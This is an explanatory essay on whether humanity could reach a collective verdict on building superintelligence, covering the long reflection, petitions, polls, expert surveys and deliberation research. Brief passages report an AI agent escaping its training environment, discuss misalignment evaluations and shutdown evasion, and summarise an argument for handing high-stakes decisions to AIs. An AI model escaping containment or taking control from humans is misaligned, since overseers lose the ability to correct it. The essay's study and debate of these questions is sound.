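# Whether global deliberation could ever reach a verdict on building superintelligence

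## The question, the four options and what would count as a verdict

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion and political strategy. Nobody has yet announced such a system, but many leading AI companies say they want to build one. Their target is the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks. Building superintelligence may be impossible to undo, and people disagree about whether it would bring abundance or end human control over the future. Some philosophers, scientists and campaigners have therefore proposed that humanity deliberate before building it.

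Every such proposal needs someone, at some point, to declare the deliberation over and the matter settled one way or the other. It is far from obvious that eight billion people could get to that point. If they could not, a waiting period meant as a pause would in effect be a permanent ban that nobody had voted for.

Most proposals for holding off on superintelligence envisage a tool-only period, in which people would go on building tools and narrow systems. The philosopher Toby Ord has given Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica as examples of what he would keep. The line between such tools and the systems to be held back is harder to draw than these examples suggest. In November 2026 AI produced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a kind of theorem proving, but Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*,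 described it as an apparent demonstration that AI can make scientific discoveries on its own.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of thinking first is the long reflection, which Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill proposed. It is a long period in which humanity works out what it values before taking irreversible steps. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord made it the second phase of a three-phase strategy. *What is existential security*, a forum post consisting mostly of quotations from the book, lists the phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or comparable ruin is low and stays low, and then begins the long reflection. Only then does it set about achieving its potential, for example by settling other star systems.

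MacAskill gave his reasons in two 2018 interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects. He points out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. He infers that people today are probably making equally deep mistakes, and that they should find them before building a civilisation around them. He thinks little would be lost by waiting. If humanity may last billions of years, ten thousand years of debate among ten billion people is like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. He hopes that well-informed people would converge on an answer in that time. If they don't, he suggests a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing and other parts pursue, for example, pure bliss.

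The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists several estimates of the length: centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill in 2018). MacAskill later wrote of "many centuries" in *What We Owe the Future*, in a passage Larks (2022) quotes in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. These figures are guesses at how long the thinking would take, or at how much delay humanity can tolerate, rather than deadlines.

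Neither philosopher made it fully clear at first whether superintelligence would arrive before or after the reflection. The order matters because a reflection that comes afterwards cannot settle whether to build superintelligence. In 2026 the writer Wei Dai asked Ord which would come first. Dai had argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that humans are currently too flawed to build such systems safely, and that time to think would not by itself fix the flaws. He had also asked of an AI pause, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?"

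Ord replied in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he had pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence and thought that MacAskill had too. He wrote that humanity need not run the risk of reaching superintelligence, and that an ideally managed world would develop narrower and safer tools. He now puts the ideal length of the reflection at thousands of years, with an upper bound of millions, the point at which humanity would start to lose an appreciable fraction of the future by waiting. Only radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy would have to wait, and other technology would continue to develop.

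His recollection of MacAskill's view doesn't match the interviews well. In them, MacAskill described a society with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", where obedient AIs ran the economy and AI systems did moral philosophy while humans kept the final judgement. He also agreed when his interviewer described a sequence in which researchers solve the control problem on the way to human-level AI and perhaps superintelligence, and the long period of philosophy comes afterwards. There are therefore two versions of the idea, and only Ord's is relevant to whether to build superintelligence.

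Ord's version of the reflection includes a test for when to end the delay. Humanity holds off on a dangerous technology until it can be sure that the risk is low, finds that the risk is unavoidable, or works out a safer form of the technology, and then adopts what it judges worth adopting. But nobody is assigned to apply the test. Ord is wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, because a formal process might get stuck in a trap, and he points out that three thousand years of moral progress managed without one. His version therefore lacks an exit rule, which would set the conditions and the vote needed to end a moratorium. Without such a rule, the process could fail in two ways. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, is the best-known critic to worry that such a reflection might never end, while Dai worries that people would end it too early out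 of collective overconfidence.

The order of the phases raises a further difficulty. If superintelligence is among the largest existential risks, then holding it back belongs to the first phase, and humanity would have to agree to do so before the reflection began. Critics cited in the *Long reflection* entry argue more generally that reaching security would already require large and irreversible decisions, including some on global governance, of exactly the kind the reflection was supposed to prepare for.

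### Four options

People deciding whether to build superintelligence have to choose among four options: build it now, delay for a fixed term, build it only once stated conditions hold, or never build it.

Building now covers any position on which development goes ahead without waiting for a collective decision. Few people defend it under that name. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes close, since it treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, though that race is for AI in general. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued more cautiously in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Two months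 later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slower pace instead. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be safe. That is a condition of sorts, but building remains the default if nobody takes a decision.

The standard example of a fixed term is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts the letter's history in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A fixed term appeals to anyone worried about deadlock because it ends on a set date without further agreement. The letter partly gave up this advantage, since "at least" set a minimum length but no maximum.

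At the other end, a comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running discussion thread, holds that humanity should carefully become more capable itself, without any AI surpassing it, "plausibly ever". The actor Stephen Fry has similarly called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and sees no need to pursue it.

### The conditional option and its two conditions

Fry said so as a signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the leading example of the conditional option. The Future of Life Institute launched it in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

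Neither condition has a threshold. "Broad" could mean two thirds of the relevant scientists or nine tenths, and the relevant scientists could be the people who build AI, the people who study its dangers, or some wider group. "Public" is just as vague. The institute released the Statement together with a poll of Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. No one is assigned to judge whether the conditions hold, and there is no deadline for doing so. Since both conditions must hold, doubts among scientists could keep the prohibition in place even if the public wanted it lifted, and vice versa. The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, so a government could grant that both hold and keep the ban anyway.

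Defenders of the Statement reply that it was never meant as a statute. Its stated aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good answer to the objection that a prohibition must be drafted before anyone calls for it. It is less helpful on the question of when to lift the prohibition, because campaigners against child labour did not promise to lift the ban later.

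The AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to the Statement's condition for lifting the prohibition. He said he would have stayed silent had the Statement simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research could proceed in practice if it had to wait for proof of safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, scientists could at most agree on how large the risk is, and somebody else would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

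The signatories do not all want the same thing. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and his colleague Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. These people could support the same prohibition for years and then disagree about whether to lift it. The Statement and the press release also differ slightly on what would be prohibited. The Statement concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the press release says "most", so a system with a few remaining weaknesses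 could be covered by the press release's wording but not the Statement's.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of conditional proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

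They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words of a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A score of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. More capable models tend to score lower, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

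This replaces the Statement's one great decision with a series of smaller ones and gives people a number to debate. It also reverses the default. Under the Statement, nobody builds until the conditions hold, while Altman and Brockman would have development continue up to the current limit. But they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and they left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

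### Consensus, verdict and compliance

Talk of humanity "agreeing" on superintelligence conflates three things that don't always occur together. Consensus means that everyone holds the same view, or nearly so. A verdict is a decision for one of the four options, reached through a recognised procedure, that people treat as settling the matter. It need not be unanimous. Compliance means that those who could build superintelligence follow the verdict.

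A country that elects a government by 52% to 48% has a verdict without consensus, and the losers mostly comply. There can also be consensus without a verdict: if nearly everyone alive came to oppose superintelligence, their opposition would bind no company until some body with authority turned it into a rule. MacAskill hopes for convergence, which would be a consensus, but his fallback of a compromise between value systems needs a verdict, since someone has to decide how much each system gets. The Statement makes scientific consensus one of the inputs to a verdict but doesn't specify a procedure for reaching that verdict.

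Part of Ball's criticism is about whether a verdict could be safely enforced, which is a separate question from whether humanity could reach one. He argued that without global coordination someone would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible, and that a body strong enough to prevent this would itself be a danger. Restraint can also occur without a verdict, when a developer chooses to wait.

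### Where matters stand in December 2026

So far all the waiting has been voluntary. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The companies chose the lengths of these delays themselves, and development continues.

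The world has no procedure for choosing among the four options. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and Amodei mentions a hotline on which the United States and China are to report AI incidents to each other. Neither is a way to decide whether to build superintelligence. The United States, where both men's companies are based, has also declared its opposition to a global authority. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the American delegation's remarks in February.

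That leaves people with a stake in the pace to set it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

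## What people disagree about now, and what discussion does to it

Karpf's question about whether the AI industry should police itself is about trust. A person could believe that superintelligence is technically safe and still oppose it because of who would control it. Other disputes are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how large the benefits would be. Still others are about values, including how much risk is acceptable and whether humans should keep running the future.

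These disagreements respond differently to evidence. Good research could narrow the gap between someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 20%. It would do much less to bring together two people who both put it at 5% but disagree about whether ending disease is worth that risk. Evidence can change values that rest on a factual mistake, but many don't. Disagreements about trust fall somewhere in between. A company or government can build a good record, but people also have to believe whoever reports on it.

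### The poll behind the Statement

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) gives the details of a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents promise enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

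The institute's headline figures were 64% and 5%. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Roughly another 11% wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette combined these two groups into the 16% who were "bought in" and classed a further 16% as ambiguous, so a fairer comparison is 64% against 16%. The 95% in Tegmark's press release line, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", is everyone outside the 5%, including people content to leave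 the matter to business.

The split within the 64% matters more for a verdict. All of them oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but 30% of the public say never, while 34% make safety a condition, and none of the four options has a majority. If scientists one day declared superintelligence safe, and everyone who had made safety a condition accepted this, they and the 16% already in favour would make up 50% of the public, with 30% still saying never. Whether the Statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" was met would then depend largely on the people now in the ambiguous group.

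Bryson Gillette also asked about policies one at a time. It found that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. At least 37% must have supported both, even though the policies differ. Answers like these show which policies people would tolerate, but not which one they would choose.

People who knew more about AI tended to be more cautious about it. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were in the "not bought in" group, compared with 49% of low scorers. But people who work in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. The poll can't show whether learning about AI makes people cautious, because the high scorers were also older and better educated, and AI workers have careers at stake.

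Opposition has lasted. Shortly before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a later study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### How answers move with the wording

Most polls ask about AI in general, and small changes to the question can affect the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an earlier poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. When the question included more detail, 72% still preferred to slow it down, but 15% preferred to speed it up.

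Mentioning the benefits probably matters more. In September 2026 Politico published a poll of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* summarises in Russian. In each country, 45% to 51% thought AI had gone far enough and developers should slow down to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for the good they might do humanity. The lowest of those figures for more powerful models is still six times the 5% in the Bryson Gillette poll, though Politico's question wasn't about superhuman models and the answer didn't include the words "as quickly as possible". Mentioning rivalry has a similar effect. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted to slow down and 40% thought the United States must not fall behind other countries even if that added risk.

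Who is surveyed matters too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used this statement. In the first, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed a year later.

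All of these polls point towards caution, but a government could not work out from any of them which of the four options to adopt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits a fixed delay, a conditional ban and even Amodei's slower pace.

### Beyond the United States

In September 2026, the polling organisations Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries, and their headlines seem to contradict each other. Gallup found that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of its countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June, and more of them expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. A median of 37% across Pew's countries were more worried than excited, and 41% felt both equally (The News International,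 2026, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*). Someone who expects useful medical advice from AI and a worse job market could easily appear as an optimist in one survey and a pessimist in the other. And since the questions were about AI in general, someone who likes today's chatbots may still oppose superintelligence.

People in rich countries are the most pessimistic about AI. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse. Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most optimistic. But the gap with India may be closing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a 14-point rise in nervousness about AI there between 2024 and 2025, the largest of any country surveyed.

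Public opinion in China is harder to determine. The same report puts China among the countries where more than 80% expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but that is a forecast, not an opinion on what to build. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, but its main subject is military AI. Neither source shows what Chinese people think about superintelligence.

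Reporting from China suggests a disagreement about facts. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people there find warnings of AI doom remote and Western, and that the authorities could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. A Chinese professor quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described similar doubts about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A demonstration that a system could evade a shutdown might change minds in Beijing, but it would do less to address China's other reason for doubt, suspicion of American calls to cooperate.

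No government has the trust of the whole world either. In seven middle-income countries, Pew Research Center found that a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. A year earlier, Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* found the EU ahead of both across a different set of 25 countries. Even a sound safety certificate might persuade only people who already trusted its issuer.

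Better control of AI would not remove the problem of trust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that they worry much more about people using AI to harm others. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would increase that worry.

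### What experts can and can't settle

Experts disagree widely about the danger. The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, but 10% for human inability to control AI causing the same outcome. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely than the first. The researchers' numbers therefore seem to be rough impressions rather than calculated estimates.

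Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) and members of the public. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a large one.

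The public in this survey was less worried than the experts. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance, and the median expert a 62% chance, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If ordinary people are nevertheless keen to slow AI down, some of their difference with experts must come from values or trust, not just higher estimates of the risk.

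Researchers have moved towards caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, found that those least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Reading about those ideas could reduce the disagreement, although people who already worry about a danger are also more likely to read about it.

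A deeper obstacle is that nobody has a reliable way to test whether a powerful system is safe. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

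A superintelligence is highly capable by definition, so scientists could not argue that it is safe because its abilities are limited. They would need some other argument to reach the broad consensus that the Statement requires, and a tool-only period would deprive them of the most direct evidence because it forbids superintelligent systems. They could still study weaker models and work on theory, but they would have to agree on how far results from weaker models apply to a superintelligence, which is much of what they already disagree about.

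### Whether the future should stay human-run

Some people would remain opposed even if forecasts were perfect. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Altman and Brockman consider human control more important than building superintelligence. A minority thinks humans should eventually give up control, but only to the right successors.

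In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and quicker to decide, and that they should then make most high-stakes decisions. On this view, the handoff should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, and until they have shown stable preferences, skill at philosophy and good judgement in smaller matters. They should also be willing to change their values in response to moral arguments, so that the mistakes of the 21st century do not become permanent.

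The case depends on how much could go wrong if humans choose badly. One of the essay's examples comes from population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives. Totalists add up all the welfare in a population. Critical-level theorists think that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. The critical-level theorist's ideal future might achieve about 1% of what the totalist thinks possible, and the critical-level theorist might consider the totalist's ideal future actively bad. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans will resolve such questions, or that they would listen if an AI told them the answer.

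An obvious objection is that this would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a human-run future might disenfranchise a far larger number of digital minds, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources near Earth while AIs direct what happens in distant space. Bentham's Bulldog adds that, on some moral views, a way of making decisions should be judged by how good the decisions are, not by who takes part.

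That last point matters most. Evidence that AIs govern wisely would matter a lot to someone who cares only about the quality of decisions, but little to someone who thinks people are entitled to run their own affairs even if they run them worse. A permanent ban would be a victory for the second person, but if the first is right, it would mean losing most of what the future could contain. This doesn't settle whether the two would agree after idealized reflection.

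### Whether national values are converging

Countries' values seem to have grown further apart in recent decades, which would make global deliberation harder. The best evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about family, religion, morality and politics since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used its data from 76 national cultures up to 2022 to test whether countries were adopting the values typical of Western democracies. They found that values had diverged, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

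This is evidence against the idea that trade, travel and the internet will produce a consensus on their own, but it is weaker evidence about what a long reflection would do. Forty years is short compared with the centuries Ord has in mind, and nobody spent those years trying to reason together about what humanity should value. A gap can also grow when every country moves in the same direction at a different speed, in which case the slower ones might later catch up.

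### What deliberation does to opinion

Political scientists have tried organised discussion on a small scale. The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed. Organisers first survey a random sample of the population. The participants then read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to experts who disagree. At the end they answer the original questions again, in private. A control group answers the same questions both times without joining the discussion, so researchers can separate the effects of discussion from those of the news.

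Discussion can change people's opinions. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive issues over a long weekend. They reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on policy and came to dislike each other less. Other work suggests that deliberation also makes people's rankings of options more orderly, which matters for voting.

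Fishkin's laboratory and Meta have run such a forum on AI, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities in each country would let chatbots draw on past conversations and behave in human-like ways, provided users knew about it. This is a conditional verdict of sorts. But disclosure is easy to check and a mistake about chatbots is easy to reverse, whereas it would be hard to check conditions on superintelligence or reverse a mistake about it.

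The 2021 Global Assembly came closer to deliberation by humanity. Its organisers chose places by a lottery weighted by population, then selected 100 people who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex and education. The members met online, with interpreters, to discuss the climate and ecological crisis and wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. It showed that people from very different countries can produce a common text, but they were not choosing between building something and banning it for ever. No government had agreed to act on what they wrote either, and a citizens' assembly on frontier AI, which some people have proposed, would face the same problem.

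Discussion can also drive people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment with about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in private answers, and views within each group had become more alike. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for what they already believe, and they may also want to look good to the others.

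Deliberative polls reduce this effect by mixing their groups and briefing them on both sides. A worldwide debate about superintelligence would mostly lack these protections. If each country held its own, Americans would mainly hear from worried Americans and Nigerians from hopeful Nigerians, and the two publics could end up further apart than they started. Mixed international groups would avoid that among their members, but billions of people who hadn't heard the arguments would have to accept a conclusion they might not have reached themselves.

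## Whether values would converge after long reflection

A deliberative poll lasts only a weekend, but supporters of the long reflection hope that centuries of deliberation would change what people value as well as which policies they prefer. MacAskill was hopeful about this in his 2018 interviews but doubtful by August 2025, when he and Fin Moorhouse published *Convergence and Compromise* through Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The essay concludes that most people probably wouldn't come to share the right values even under reasonably good conditions. A verdict on superintelligence might require much less agreement than shared values would.

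### How idealized reflection works

Idealized reflection means working out what people would value if they had full information, enough time and sound reasoning. Every version has a starting set of values, a procedure for correcting them and an output that counts as what the person really values. Suppose a man wants to ban a food additive because he believes it poisons children. He starts with concern for children and hostility to the additive. The correction is to show him evidence that the additive is harmless, and the output keeps the concern and drops the hostility. This case is easy because his only mistake was about a fact. If two of his values conflict, the procedure also needs a rule for which one gives way, and evidence alone can't supply that rule.

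John Rawls described the best-known procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgements, which are moral judgements they make calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement clash, the person revises one of them, and continues until all the principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. For example, the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible implies that a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who finds this abhorrent can amend the principle or decide that their reaction was mistaken. The method allows either, so two careful people could start with the same judgements and reach different equilibria. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same one.

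In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealized reflection to humanity as a whole. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should similarly work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

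Yudkowsky's proposal can't help anyone decide whether to build a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would do the reflecting. But he was unusually explicit about what to do when people's idealized wishes conflict. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less consensus than steering humanity towards a specific outcome. The AI would keep options open and wait where the future depended on choices humanity had not yet made. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would shut down safely.

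A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates this with pizza. If nearly everyone wants not to be killed by a rogue AI but people disagree about toppings, a friendly AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. That works because people can eat different pizzas, but a decision about whether to build superintelligence would affect everyone on the planet, whatever they wanted.

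If humanity applied Yudkowsky's rules to the decision about superintelligence, it could wait for ever. Building superintelligence and permanently renouncing it would both close off options, so the rules would favour waiting for as long as people's idealized wishes did not converge. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky raised a similar worry, that his rules would create inertia and require "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could replace them with better ones. He suggested that a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure, but did not say how large a majority.

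### Reasons to expect convergence

Much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. In an example from the Forethought essay, two people disagree about euthanasia only because they expect legalising it to have different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. If these mistakes account for most present disagreement, a long reflection could bring people close to agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Minds better suited to it might settle questions that humans have failed to answer for millennia. But this, like Yudkowsky's scheme, depends on superintelligence already existing.

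Past moral change also seems to have a direction. Over the last few centuries, slavery lost its defenders, women gained rights, and democracy became so widely respected that most dictatorships now claim to practise it. If people changed their minds because they became wiser and better informed, more reflection should bring more agreement. Ord reasons similarly in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He points out that humanity made this progress when only a tiny number of people, often out of touch with one another, were free to think about such things. If humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, he argues, "we should get there".

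Moorhouse and MacAskill draw a weaker conclusion from the same history. People with modern values will naturally judge that history has been moving towards the truth. The liberal trend might be an accident of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War, or it might depend on economic conditions that advanced AI would end. People's values also converge under pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And much of the progress came from mistreated groups who protested and organised for themselves. Farmed chickens can't do that, and neither can people who don't yet exist, although a decision about superintelligence would affect future people more than anyone.

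Moral realists have another reason to expect agreement. They think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so careful people should tend towards the same answers, as they do in physics. Derek Parfit, a prominent recent realist, claimed that nearly everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to show that the best versions of three rival traditions already agree about which acts are wrong. The three are Kantian ethics, which looks for principles everyone could will; consequentialism, which looks at outcomes; and contractualism, which looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject.

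Critics have replied that followers of the three traditions would still disagree about why those acts are wrong. This would hardly matter for a verdict on superintelligence, since people need only agree on what to do. A bigger problem is that Parfit had to revise each theory to make their conclusions match, and many followers of each theory reject his revised version.

Parfit also thought that a merely possible disagreement between ideal reasoners would challenge moral beliefs much less than a deep disagreement between actual people. The blog post *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) objects that he only asserted this, and asks what new evidence we get from the fact that people actually hold a view. The objection is fair if the question is whether a moral belief is true. But a verdict on building superintelligence depends on actual people, so a view that nobody holds can't block it.

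Agreement in belief might not be enough anyway, since people act on what they want. The philosopher Michael Smith had "some confidence" that fully rational people would come to want the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith hadn't given adequate grounds for expecting this. Realism also wouldn't guarantee an answer to every moral question. Enoch notes in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realists need only believe that some moral truths are objective. There might be no objective answer to how much risk one generation may take on behalf of its descendants.

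### Reasons to expect divergence

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. The Forethought essay explains that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them is weak evidence that people share ultimate values. Hedonists think a life goes well when it contains pleasure, and preference theorists think it goes well when people get what they want. Both want to cure diseases. But a hedonist with much more advanced technology might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, and a preference theorist could consider that a poor life.

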